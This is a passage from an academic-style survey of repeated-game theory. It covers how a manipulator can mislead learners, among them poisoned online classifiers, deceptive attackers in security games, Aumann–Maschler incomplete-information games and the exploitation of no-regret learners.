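The learner with the longer memory loses more because a long record is slow to change in either direction. Once the record is misleading, the manipulator can stop pretending and still benefit from the false belief. Against a forgetful learner, the benefit fades soon after the pretence ends. This may seem odd after Kloft and Laskov's result, but their attacker only has to move the average far enough to get one malicious request through, while a manipulator in a repeated game also cares how long the false belief lasts.

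In this model, the manipulator gains more per round from the averaging learner than from the forgetful one whenever the cost c is positive, because κ·e^(−c/κ) is then greater than κ − c. When κ and c are both 1, the manipulator gains 0.37 per round from the averaging learner and nothing from the forgetful one.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove a more general result for learners that remember only the last m rounds. In a long enough game, the manipulator can repeat one well-chosen cycle of actions and lose only a fixed amount compared with the best possible plan. With three actions and a one-round memory, the loss is at most ten times the largest single-round payoff, however long the game lasts. The best average payoff per round therefore approaches the cycle's average as the game gets longer.

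### When would an attacker choose to act?

An experiment in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) helps separate the effects of memory and of having fewer rounds left. An attacker could alter a limited number of examples in a stream of 400, and a classifier updated after each example. The classifier's step size (how far it moves in response to one example) stayed constant, shrank slowly or shrank quickly. The attacker aimed either to spoil the final classifier or to cause as many errors as possible over the whole stream.

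| Step size | Only the final classifier counts | Errors over the whole stream count |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | mostly at the end | mostly at the start |
| Shrinks slowly | mostly at the end | mostly at the start |
| Shrinks quickly | mostly at the start | mostly at the start |

The table shows where two of Wang and Chaudhuri's attack methods placed their changes, though on two image data sets one of them spread its changes more evenly when the whole stream counted. With a constant step size, the classifier learns the same way whatever the attacker's goal, so the changes must move from the end of the stream to the start because earlier changes can benefit the attacker over more rounds. When only the final classifier counts, those extra rounds give no advantage, and the step size determines the timing. If the step size shrinks quickly, the first few examples have an outsized influence.

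A third method altered a block of examples at the start and then others at regular intervals. It was the most effective overall when results were measured over the whole stream. The later changes maintain the effect of the earlier ones, like the repeated pretending that a forgetful learner requires. But Wang and Chaudhuri limited the number of changes instead of penalizing each one, so the experiment can't show when further changes stop being worthwhile.

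### What happens when the learner can't be fooled any further?

Saturation can mean a limit on how wrong the learner can be in any one round, or a limit on how much the manipulator can win in total. These limits have opposite effects on the trend.

Kloft and Laskov's detector has a limit of the first kind when the attacker controls only a fraction ν of the traffic and the record has a fixed weight. Attack requests push the average away from its starting point, and clean requests pull it back, more strongly the further it has moved. The two effects balance at ν/(1 − ν) radii, so an attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the average by no more than about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit stops an attacker who needs to shift the average by a whole radius, but a manipulator who profits from the error in every round would keep profiting at a steady rate.

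We can add a limit of this kind to the averaging model by assuming that estimates above 0.5 bring the manipulator no extra benefit. When κ and c are both 1, this halves the long-run gain per round, but the gain per round still rises with the length of the game.

A limit on total winnings reverses the trend. Suppose a pool shark's opponent has only 2 to lose. At every length shown in the table, the shark's best plan is to play badly only in round 1. In a four-round game, this wins the shark 1.83 and costs 1. In a game of eight rounds or more, it wins the full 2, so the total gain stays at 1 and the average gain per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

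| Per-round gain against the averaging learner | T = 4 | T = 8 | T = 16 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| No benefit from estimates above 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total winnings limited to 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |

Nguyen and Sinha's games have no obvious limit of the second kind, since every target is worth as much in step 8 as in step 1. The two reasons they give correspond to the recurring cost and dilution, but in the averaging model the average still rises with both. So the drop they found probably has a further cause, such as the one-off profit in the last step or a weaker search for plans in longer games.

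## How much can a player gain when the opponent expects deception?

Nguyen and Sinha's defender takes the attack record at face value, without considering that the attacker may have raided a poor target on purpose. A more suspicious learner would know that the manipulator has something to hide, work out how a clever manipulator would hide it, and interpret every action accordingly. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this situation in the 1960s, in reports to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) explains that they wanted to model repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, where any move might reveal what a side knew.

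### A secret that both players know about

In Aumann and Maschler's basic model, the players repeat a zero-sum game that has several possible versions, called states. Chance picks the state once, at the start, with probabilities that both players know. Only the manipulator learns the state, so it serves as the manipulator's type. The players see each other's actions but don't see the payoffs during the game. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, point out that seeing the payoffs would quickly reveal the state.

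Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses an example recast here with a poacher and a ranger. Animals gather at one of two waterholes, north or south, with equal probability, and only the poacher knows which. In each round he raids one waterhole and the ranger guards one. If he raids the waterhole with the animals while she guards the other, he gains 1 and she loses 1. Otherwise both get 0.

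If the game lasts one round, the poacher should go straight to the animals. The ranger can only guess where they are, so the poacher gets 1/2 on average. If he uses the same strategy in a longer game, she learns where the animals are from his first move and guards the right waterhole from then on. His total is still 1/2 on average, however long the game lasts.

If he ignores what he knows and tosses a coin in every round, the ranger learns nothing from his raids, and he averages 1/4 per round whatever she does. If he uses his knowledge openly, he gets 1/2 once, but the ranger then knows where the animals are and can hold him to 0 in every later round.

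### When to hide, reveal or mislead

Let p be the learner's probability that the state is the first of two, here that the animals are in the north. The non-revealing value, u(p), is what the manipulator earns per round if it ignores its secret and both players otherwise play as well as possible. If the poacher raids the north with probability x, he expects px when the ranger guards the south and (1 − p)(1 − x) when she guards the north. He does best by making these equal, which means choosing x = 1 − p, so

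u(p) = p(1 − p).

This is 1/4 when p is 1/2, and it falls to 0 as the ranger becomes certain.

The manipulator can also reveal part of the secret by letting its first action depend partly on the state, which moves the learner's belief up or down, and then ignore the secret. Renault shows that the manipulator can produce any set of beliefs this way, provided that they average to the learner's initial belief. It can therefore earn the average of u at those beliefs, with the same weights. The best such average is cav u(p), where cav u, the concavification of u, is the smallest concave function that never goes below u. Its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph of u.

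Aumann and Maschler proved that the value per round (the manipulator's average payoff when both players play as well as possible) converges to cav u(p) as the game gets longer. The best long-run strategy therefore depends on the shape of u. In the waterhole game, u is concave, so the poacher should reveal nothing. Gilpin and Sandholm describe the same game with the signs reversed, so that the informed player loses 1 wherever the poacher gains 1. In that version u is convex, and the informed player should act openly on the secret because this avoids every loss.

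In a third game, devised by Shmuel Zamir, the manipulator gains by misleading the learner some of the time. The two states are equally likely, and the table shows the manipulator's payoffs.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, manipulator plays up | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State A, manipulator plays down | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State B, manipulator plays up | 0 | 4 | −2 |
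| State B, manipulator plays down | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A learner who knew the state would play middle in A and left in B, and the manipulator would get nothing. If the manipulator ignored the state, the learner could play right, and the manipulator would again average 0. Suppose instead that the manipulator chooses up with probability 3/4 and down with probability 1/4 in state A, and does the reverse in state B. It then repeats the chosen action in every round. A learner who sees up will believe that the state is A with probability 3/4. The learner would then lose an average of 3 per round by playing left, or 1 by playing middle or right. The manipulator therefore earns 1 per round forever.

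The learner in this game knows the manipulator's strategy, and its beliefs are correct on average, since three-quarters of the games in which it sees up are in state A. If it responds to up by playing middle, it loses nothing in those games but 4 per round in the other quarter, so the manipulator gains only in games where its action suggested the wrong state. A learner can therefore fully expect deception and still lose a fixed amount to it in every round.

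### Why the extra gain shrinks

In a short game, the manipulator can earn more than cav u(p). For example, the poacher gets 1/2 in a one-round game, although his long-run value is 1/4. To earn this extra payoff, the manipulator has to act differently in different states, and the more its actions depend on the state, the more they move the learner's belief. The extra payoff fades in longer games because the learner's belief can move only a limited amount.

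Write pₜ for the learner's belief after t rounds. If the learner updates by Bayes' rule and knows the manipulator's strategy, its beliefs form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next belief is always the current belief. (A learner who expected the next observation to raise its belief should have raised it already.) For a martingale,

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²].

When we add this up over n rounds, everything on the right cancels except E[pₙ²] − p². Because pₙ lies between 0 and 1, its square is at most pₙ, which has an average of p. The expected sum of the squared movements is therefore at most p − p², or p(1 − p), however long the game lasts.

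If the squares of n movements have a fixed total, the movements add up to the most when they are all the same size. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

expected total movement ≤ √(n × p(1 − p)).

For a learner who starts at p = 1/2, the limit on total movement is 5 over 100 rounds and 50 over 10,000 rounds, so the limit on average movement per round falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

Renault's proof turns this into a limit on payoffs. In each round, the learner plays what would be best if the manipulator were ignoring its secret, given the current belief. The manipulator then earns at most u(pₜ) plus 2M times the expected movement of the belief in that round, where M is the largest payoff, positive or negative, in any single round. Since the beliefs average out to p, the average of u(pₜ) can't exceed cav u(p). So

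value per round ≤ cav u(p) + 2M√(p(1 − p)) / √n.

The extra gain per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Renault also reports that the value per round never rises as the game gets longer. Against the averaging learner in the earlier model, by contrast, the manipulator's average gain rose with the length of the game. Renault's result depends on the learner knowing how the manipulator's payoffs might vary. A learner who thinks it may be facing someone committed to a fixed strategy can lose more through the manipulator's reputation.

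### Does the learner need to know the manipulator's strategy?

The learner in this proof must know the manipulator's strategy to calculate its beliefs, which is a strong assumption. Renault describes another method, based on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell, that works against any strategy.

In the waterhole game, the ranger would keep two scores. The north score is the share of rounds in which the poacher raided the north while she guarded the south, which is his average payoff if the animals are in the north. The south score is the same with the directions swapped. She tries to keep both scores at or below 1/4. If only one score is above 1/4, she guards that waterhole. If both are, she guards each waterhole with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds 1/4. If neither is, she can guard either one.

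Whatever the poacher does, the expected excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The ranger needs to know which states are possible and what the poacher would earn in each, but she doesn't have to guess what any raid was meant to make her think.

### How quickly does the extra gain shrink in the waterhole game?

Renault gives a formula that calculates a game's value from the value of the same game with one fewer round. The table shows the results for the waterhole game when both waterholes are equally likely. The figures for 100 rounds are approximate.

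| Rounds | Poacher's total | Per round | Extra per round over 1/4 | Martingale limit on the extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.321 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.32 | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

In the two-round game, the poacher tosses a coin to decide where to go in round 1 and goes to the animals in round 2, which earns him 1/4 in the first round and 1/2 in the second. In longer games, he can do slightly better by going to the animals slightly more than half the time before the last round.

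A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that r rounds remain after the current one and that the ranger's belief is 1/2. If the poacher goes to the right waterhole with probability 1/2 + δ, he gains δ/2 now. The ranger's belief moves to 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, and hiding the rest of the secret is then worth 1/4 − δ² per round instead of 1/4. His net gain is

δ/2 − rδ²,

which is largest when δ = 1/(4r) and then equals 1/(16r). With 50 rounds left, he should lean towards the animals by only half a percentage point. Adding up these small gains over the whole game gives a total that grows roughly like (ln n)/16. The total extra gain never stops growing, but going from 8 rounds to 100 adds only about 0.16 to it.

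As in the snare game, how the gain changes with game length depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark is facing a ranger who knows where the animals are, the poacher's per-round gain falls from 0.32 over four rounds to 0.29 over eight, then levels off at 0.25. If the benchmark is tossing a coin in every round, the gain shrinks to zero.

### Games in which the secret is worth a fixed total

The extra gain can shrink more slowly or more quickly than in the waterhole game. Sandomirskiy studies "almost-fair" games, in which u(p) is 0 for every p, so neither player has an advantage unless the informed player uses the secret. Since cav u(p) is then also 0, everything the informed player earns is extra.

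Zamir also constructed the first almost-fair game in which the total grows like √n, the fastest rate possible under the martingale limit. The manipulator can move the learner's belief by about 1/√n in every round and profit a little each time. The waterhole poacher would lose more than he gained by revealing information this quickly, because moving the ranger's belief away from 1/2 lowers what he can earn by hiding the rest. In an almost-fair game, hiding earns 0 at every belief, so moving the belief doesn't lower what the manipulator can earn by hiding.

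In other almost-fair games, the total stops growing. Suppose the poacher in the waterhole game now loses 1 whenever he raids the empty waterhole while the ranger is at the other one. Tossing a coin then earns him nothing on average, because the wasted trips cancel out the successful ones. This matches a game that Sandomirskiy takes from work by Victor Domansky and Victoria Kreps. The poacher's best strategy is to go straight to the animals, which earns 1/2 in round 1 and nothing afterwards. His total is 1/2 however many rounds are played, so he averages 0.125 per round over four rounds, 0.063 over eight and 0.005 over a hundred.

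Sandomirskiy's main example is a market in which an insider and an uninformed trader repeatedly trade an asset worth either 0 or 1, and only the insider knows which. In each round both name a price, and whoever names the higher one buys a unit from the other at that price. If they can name any price between 0 and 1, the insider's total profit over n rounds grows like √n. If there is a smallest unit of currency, such as a cent, the total stays below a fixed limit however many times they trade.

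The smallest price unit prevents the insider from making small profits through tiny price changes that reveal almost nothing. Any change must be at least a cent, and a change that large gives the other trader substantial information. In the insider's best strategy, the price moves up or down one unit at a time until it reaches the asset's true value, when the insider has no private information left.

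Sandomirskiy proves a more general version of this result. In an almost-fair game with finitely many states and actions, the total stays bounded if the learner needs only finitely many strategies to play optimally, at every belief, against an opponent who ignores the secret. In the market with cents, for example, the uninformed trader can round the asset's expected value down to the nearest cent. The total grows like √n if the learner instead has only one optimal strategy at each belief, this strategy changes over some range of beliefs, and the game meets one further technical condition.

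### What if there are many possible secrets?

A manipulator whose secret could take a thousand values might seem much harder to learn about than one with only two. Neyman (2018), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, shows that the number of values matters surprisingly little. With d possible states, the older limit on the extra gain per round was M√(d − 1)/√n. Neyman reduced it to

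M√(2 ln d) / √n.

For a thousand states, this lowers the limit from about 31.6M/√n to 3.7M/√n, about three times Neyman's limit for two states. Neyman also constructed games in which the extra gain is of this order, so no general limit can grow much more slowly with the number of states.

The 1/√n rate can fail when there are infinitely many states. In *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States* (2012), Sandomirskiy found games in which the extra gain shrinks more slowly because the learner starts out too uncertain for the usual limits to apply. These games also need infinitely many actions. When the secret can be any number in a continuous range, Sandomirskiy can construct a game in which the extra gain doesn't shrink to zero, but only by using payoffs that jump at every possible value of the secret. These exceptions don't apply to a poacher with a few possible sets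 of preferences and a few sites to raid.

### What if the secret changes?

Everything so far assumes the state stays the same throughout the game. If the animals moved to a random waterhole every night, whatever the ranger learned from one raid would be useless the next day. The poacher could go straight to the animals in every round and average 1/2 however long the game lasted.

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which the state occasionally changes and only the informed player sees the change. When the state is fixed, the informed player has an optimal strategy that reveals information only in the first round. When the state can change, the learner's belief between observations drifts back towards the long-run average, and the informed player may reveal information repeatedly. The best strategy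 alternates between hiding and revealing. The martingale limit no longer applies, because each change of state creates new uncertainty that the informed player can use.

### Deception in two-step and three-step security games

Security games are usually not zero-sum, so Aumann and Maschler's theorem doesn't cover most of them. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, calculates what happens in short ones when the defender expects deception. The attacker has one of several types, which differ in their payoffs from each target. The defender knows how likely each type is at the start and, after every attack, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, based on the attacker's strategy. Both players choose simultaneously in each round. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, given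 the defender's beliefs.

An attack counted as a lie if it wasn't a myopic best response, and the results for each setting were averaged over 220 random games. With two attacker types, the attacker lied most when the defender was quite unsure of its type and least when the defender was nearly certain, since a nearly certain defender's mind is hard to change. The attacker also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough resources to guard them all.

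In games with four targets, the attacker was somewhat more likely to lie at step 1 when there were three steps instead of two. A lie at step 1 of the longer game can benefit the attacker twice, and the attacker can repeat it. Attackers who lied at step 1 often lied again at step 2. Those who were honest at step 1 rarely started lying at step 2 if the defender had thought their true type likely from the start, because by then they were unlikely to change the defender's belief.

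The researchers didn't compare payoffs between the two game lengths, so more lying at step 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker gained more per step. Their method would be hard to extend to longer games, since a three-step game with only five targets took more than 24 minutes to solve.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of the defender's expectations. In three-step games with two types and five targets, the researchers compared three cases:

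- an honest attacker against a defender who assumes honesty
- a deceptive attacker against a defender who assumes honesty
- a deceptive attacker against a defender who allows for deception.

The defender updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule in all three. When the defender assumed honesty, deception greatly helped the attacker and greatly hurt the defender. Both effects were far smaller when the defender allowed for deception. So a large part of a manipulator's gain in a short game may come from the learner's trust, and experiments with trusting learners, like Nguyen and Sinha's, probably overstate what a manipulator could gain against a wary one.

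In one small case, deception adds nothing to the attacker's payoff, however many steps the game lasts. The game has two targets, two attacker types and one guard. The attacker sees the probabilities with which the guard will cover each target before choosing where to attack, and the defender never randomises over which probabilities to announce. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium in which the attacker plays the myopic best response at every step.

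The earlier example of a ranger who guards one of two sites has almost the same layout, but the poacher there gained by pretending in both the four-step and the eight-step game. That ranger was trying to estimate how precisely he chose between the sites, and she did not consider that he might be raiding the worse one on purpose.

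## Which learners can be exploited at a constant rate however long the game?

A ranger who allows for deception needs a list of what a poacher might be hiding, but many learning algorithms need no such list. They keep a running total of what each of their actions would have earned so far and favour those with the highest totals. A manipulator can exploit some of these algorithms, including some that pass the standard test of a good learner, at a steady rate for as long as the game lasts.

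### Regret

The standard test uses regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. If the manipulator plays a₁, a₂ and so on, and the learner plays b₁, b₂ and so on, the learner's regret after T rounds is

max over b of Σₜ u(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

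Follow the leader, which always picks the action with the highest total so far, fails this test. Machine-learning researchers call this rule empirical risk minimization. It would be the right rule against an opponent who drew every action at random from a fixed distribution, and Ahmadi and colleagues treat the learner as falsely believing that it faces such an opponent. In Hartline's example with two actions, whichever action the learner picks in a round earns 0 and the other earns 1. The learner earns nothing, although sticking with either action would have earned about half a point per round. An opponent can do the same to any learner that never randomises, because the learner's next action is predictable.

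Exponential weights avoids the trap by randomising. If S(b) is the total for action b, the learner picks b with probability

P(b) = exp(ηS(b)) / Σ exp(ηS(b′)),

where the sum runs over all the learner's actions b′. This is the quantal response formula with past totals in place of expected payoffs and a learning rate, η, in place of λ. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate suits the length of the game, Hartline bounds the regret per round by 2√(ln k / T) for a learner with k actions. With three actions, the bound is 0.21 for a game of 100 rounds and 0.02 for one of 10,000.

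Exponential weights and follow the leader are both mean-based, a term Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on auctions. A mean-based learner almost never picks an action whose total payoff is far behind another's. In the definition used in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019), if one action's total trails another's by more than gT, the learner picks the trailing action with probability at most g, where g shrinks to zero as T grows.

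### A long pretence, then a long run of profit

Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which a manipulator can exploit any mean-based learner. The table gives the manipulator's payoff first. The learner's payoff of 0.1 replaces a very small number to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
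| Manipulator plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator wants to play down while the learner plays right, but can't achieve this by committing openly. Suppose the manipulator commits to playing up with probability p. If p is below 1/2, the learner plays middle and the manipulator loses 2. If p is between 1/2 and about 0.91, the learner plays right and the manipulator averages 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. If p is higher, the learner plays left and the manipulator gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

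In Hartline's version of the argument, the manipulator plays up for the first half of the game and down for the second half. The next table shows the learner's totals over 100 rounds if the learner follows the leader, starts with left and breaks later ties in favour of right.

| After round | Total for left | Total for middle | Total for right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | left |
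| 55 | 0 | −45 | 0 | right |
| 100 | −45 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

The manipulator earns 0 in each of the first 55 rounds and 2 in each of the last 45, an average of 0.9 per round. If the learner's payoff of 0.1 were closer to zero, the learner would stop playing left sooner and the average would approach 1.

From round 56 on, the manipulator always plays down, so middle would earn the learner 1 per round. The learner stays with right because middle's total still includes the 50 points it would have lost in the first half. Hartline describes the problem as reliance on "stale cumulative averages". Even so, the learner finishes with no regret. It gains 5 from left in the first half, loses 5 from left at the start of the second half, and gets 0 from right after that. No single action played throughout the game would have earned more than this total of 0. The regret test doesn't detect the mistake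 because it compares the learner only with such actions, and always playing middle would have lost 50 points in the first half. Swap regret is a stricter test that detects this mistake.

The manipulator gets 0 against left whatever it plays, so its pretence doesn't lower its payoff in any single round, but it does use up rounds.

### Why the pretence takes a fixed share of the game

Each round of up puts middle one point further behind, and each round of down brings it one point closer. The manipulator therefore needs about one round of up for each profitable round of down. If it plays up for only ten rounds, it can then earn 2 in each of nine rounds, or 18 in total, before middle catches up. If it kept playing down after that, the learner would switch to middle and the manipulator would lose 2 per round.

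The manipulator can't just repeat the ten-round pretence. Left's total is now −9, and each further round of up adds only 0.1 to it, so the learner would need to see 90 more before it played left again. Until then, the learner would play right, and the manipulator would lose 2 in every round of up. A single ten-round pretence is therefore worth 0.18 per round in a game of 100 rounds and 0.018 in a game of 1,000. To earn 0.9 per round in the longer game, the manipulator has to pretend for 500 rounds.

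Deng and colleagues prove that this kind of scaling holds for mean-based learners in general. The learner's choice depends on which total is highest, and multiplying every total by the same number doesn't change that. A plan that sets what to do in each fraction of the game therefore gives the manipulator nearly the same average payoff at any large T. The averaging learner in the earlier model behaved the same way, which is why the manipulator there pretended for a fixed share of the game, about 37%.

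The "nearly" matters in short games. Follow the leader switches abruptly, but exponential weights starts by playing all three actions with equal probability and shifts gradually. The table below shows what the manipulator would average by playing up for half the game and down for the other half. The exponential-weights learner has a learning rate of 1/√T.

| Manipulator's payoff per round | T = 8 | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Long run |
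|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner follows the leader | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Learner uses exponential weights | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In the eight-round game, the manipulator would do better to commit openly and get 0, because the exponential-weights learner is too slow to settle on left, and the manipulator loses 2 whenever it plays up and the learner picks anything else. As the game gets longer, this early loss becomes a smaller share of the total, and the gain per round against this learner rises towards its long-run constant.

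### Two cases where no-regret learning is enough

Deng and colleagues also prove that a manipulator can't gain a steady amount per round over the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner with only two actions. If the actions are left and right, switching to "always left" would change the learner's play only in the rounds when it played right. A no-regret learner wouldn't have gained much from that switch, so right must have been about as good as left in those rounds. The same holds for the rounds when it played left. The learner was therefore close to best-responding in both sets of rounds, and a manipulator can average at most the Stackelberg value against a best response. The argument fails with three actions, because "always middle" also changes the rounds in which left was the best choice.

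The second case is zero-sum games. Take the manipulator's actions over the whole game and treat them as one mixed strategy. Some single action of the learner's would have held that mixture to the value of the game, V, which in a zero-sum game equals the Stackelberg value. A no-regret learner does almost as well as that action, so the most the manipulator can earn is

T × V + the learner's regret.

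Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, describe the learner's regret as a reservoir from which the manipulator can draw. With the usual learning rate, regret grows in proportion to √T, so the manipulator's extra gain per round shrinks to zero. With follow the leader, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the extra gain per round need not shrink.

### The deception bonus in specially built games

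Ahmadi and colleagues measure how much more a player gains by deceiving a learner than by committing openly to a strategy. This deception bonus can depend on the length of the game in very different ways when the learner uses follow the leader.

Some games have no bonus. In one example, the manipulator would earn 10 if the learner played a certain action, but the learner always earns more from another one. No history of play can make the learner switch, so the manipulator can only best respond to what the learner does anyway.

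In a variant of the earlier game, the learner can guess left, guess right or sit out. The manipulator has a third action that takes a large amount, B, from a learner who sits out. The manipulator first wins 1 in each of two rounds by doing the opposite of what the learner is about to guess. The learner has then seen left and right once each, so it sits out and loses B. It never sits out again, and the manipulator wins 1 in every later round. The manipulator's total over T rounds is B + T − 1, whereas open commitment earns almost nothing. The bonus per round falls quickly at first but never drops below 1. If B is 11, it is 3.5 over four rounds, 2.25 over eight and 1.1 over a hundred.

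In another example, the manipulator can win a prize only once, and only after playing each of its other actions an exact number of times, so that the learner's totals cancel out. With four such actions and payoffs based on the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, this takes 12,901 rounds, including the one in which the manipulator collects the prize. Deception gains nothing in shorter games. In longer games, the prize stays the same size, so the gain per round shrinks again.

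### The bonus in random games

To find out how large the bonus usually is, Ahmadi and colleagues generated random zero-sum games and random general-sum games, in which the two players' payoffs were independent. All payoffs lay between −1 and 1, and each point on their graphs is an average over 500 games.

Their method for finding the best sequence works because follow the leader responds only to how many times the manipulator has played each action, not to the order. Two histories with the same counts lead to the same next move, so a computer can work through the possible counts and keep only the best total for each. With three actions and 25 rounds, there are about 847 billion possible sequences but only 3,276 possible sets of counts.

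With three actions for each player, the bonus per round stayed about the same as games got longer, though it was consistently low in general-sum games. When Ahmadi and colleagues fixed the length at 25 rounds and added more actions, the bonus grew in zero-sum games but stayed fairly flat in general-sum ones. They suggest that with more actions, the manipulator is more likely to have a very good reply to whatever the learner does. In general-sum games, extra actions also create more outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain by deceiving.

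Much of the bonus in zero-sum games may come from predicting the learner, with little pretending involved. In the game of guessing left or right, for instance, a manipulator who knows the learner's next guess wins every round by playing the myopic best response, without ever sacrificing payoff. The same reasoning applies to any zero-sum game in which the manipulator has a reply to each of the learner's actions that earns more than the value of the game. Myopic play alone then guarantees a bonus of at least some fixed amount per round, however long the game.

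This makes the flat bonus in zero-sum games less surprising, but it also means the bonus overstates what a false belief is worth. Subtracting what a myopic manipulator would earn against the same learner would isolate the value of the false belief. This would be especially useful in general-sum games, where a steady bonus is harder to explain by prediction alone.

### Why did the security games point the other way?

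Nguyen and Sinha found a lower payoff per step in longer games, while Ahmadi and colleagues found a roughly constant bonus per round. The two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Random games | Security games |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's method | follows the leader | fits a behaviour model, then chooses the best patrol |
| What the manipulator faces in a round | one action that it can predict exactly | a patrol spread at random over the targets |
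| Manipulator's moves per round | one action | up to 50 attacks |
| Manipulator's options | three actions when the length varied | 12, 20 or 28 targets |
| Manipulator's plan | the best possible | the best found by a local search |
| Benchmark | manipulator commits openly | equilibrium in which the defender leads |
| Games per average | 500 | 60 |

The choice of benchmark can't explain the disagreement. Each benchmark is a constant payoff per round, so switching between them shifts the average gain by the same amount at every game length and can't turn a flat trend into a falling one.

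The learner's predictability may be a better explanation. A player facing a follow-the-leader learner in a zero-sum game can profit in almost every round. An attacker facing a randomised patrol knows only the odds at each target, and if the patrol is the equilibrium one, no target is especially profitable. The attacker has to make one profitable by misleading the defender, so the one-off profit in the last step matters more in patrol games, and a longer game averages that profit over more steps. Another possible explanation is that the search for plans was weaker in the eight-step games.

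The results may also be compatible, because "roughly linear" growth allows for a small one-off gain on top of a steady one, as in the game where the manipulator wins B once and 1 in most other rounds. The per-round average in the random games would then also be lower over eight rounds than over four.

Researchers can't settle the question by applying Ahmadi and colleagues' exact method directly to the security games. The defender's fitted model depends on which patrol was in place during each attack, so the order of the attacks matters as well as their counts. Researchers could instead run a local search on the random games. If the average payoff fell with game length there too, the search would be the likely cause.

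### Learners that adapt quickly

Stale totals caused the trouble in Deng and colleagues' game. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) tested a learner that instead quickly stops relying on past rounds. Their game has three actions arranged in a cycle. The manipulator earns 1 when both players choose the same action. The learner earns 1 for choosing the action after the manipulator's in the cycle, 1/2 for the action before it, and 0 for the same one. The Stackelberg value is 1/3, which the manipulator gets by committing to play each action with equal probability.

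The learner uses online gradient descent. It keeps a probability for each action, and after each round it moves these probabilities a small step towards the actions that would have given a higher payoff. The simulation ran for T = 100,000 rounds with a step size of 1/√T, or about 0.003. This learner has low regret over every stretch of the game, including the whole game.

The manipulator plays action 1 until the learner has shifted entirely to action 2. It then plays action 2 until the learner has shifted entirely to action 3, and so on around the cycle. During each shift, the probability that the two players match falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the manipulator averages 1/2. In the simulation, it averaged 0.498 and changed actions 157 times.

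This gain comes with a real cost of pretending. Halfway through each move, the learner becomes more likely to play the next action than the current one, and a myopic manipulator would switch at that point. By waiting, the manipulator gives up an average of 1/4 per round over the whole cycle. But the wait is what brings the learner all the way to the next action, where the manipulator can match it with near certainty. Against a learner in this position, a myopic best response would average 3/4 per round. The per-round gain over open commitment is therefore

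(3/4 − 1/3) − 1/4 = 1/6.

A manipulator who always switched early would average only about 1/3, because the learner's probabilities would drift towards 1/3 each. As in the earlier averaging model, a recurring loss doesn't have to reduce the average gain over time. Here the manipulator takes the loss in every cycle and still comes out ahead by the same amount each time.

The pretence also takes up a much smaller share of the game than against a mean-based learner. Each move lasts 633 rounds, about 0.6% of the simulation. In a game of a million rounds, with the step size adjusted to match, each move would last 2,000 rounds, or 0.2%. Once an action's probability reaches zero, further bad results can't lower it, so the learner doesn't build up a large deficit that the manipulator would have to reverse. Many short pretences therefore work here, whereas only a long one worked in Deng and colleagues'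 game.

The manipulator gains little from the first move because the learner starts with equal probabilities and has to be drawn into a corner. That start-up period would take up about a fifth of a 100-round game, so the average gain would be noticeably lower than in the simulation.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

The plans above are simple, but the games were built to make them work. In an arbitrary game, the best sequence can be very hard to find. Deng and colleagues described the search as steering the learner's totals along a path and left open how to find the best one. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, asked whether a fast algorithm exists for mean-based learners. (Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

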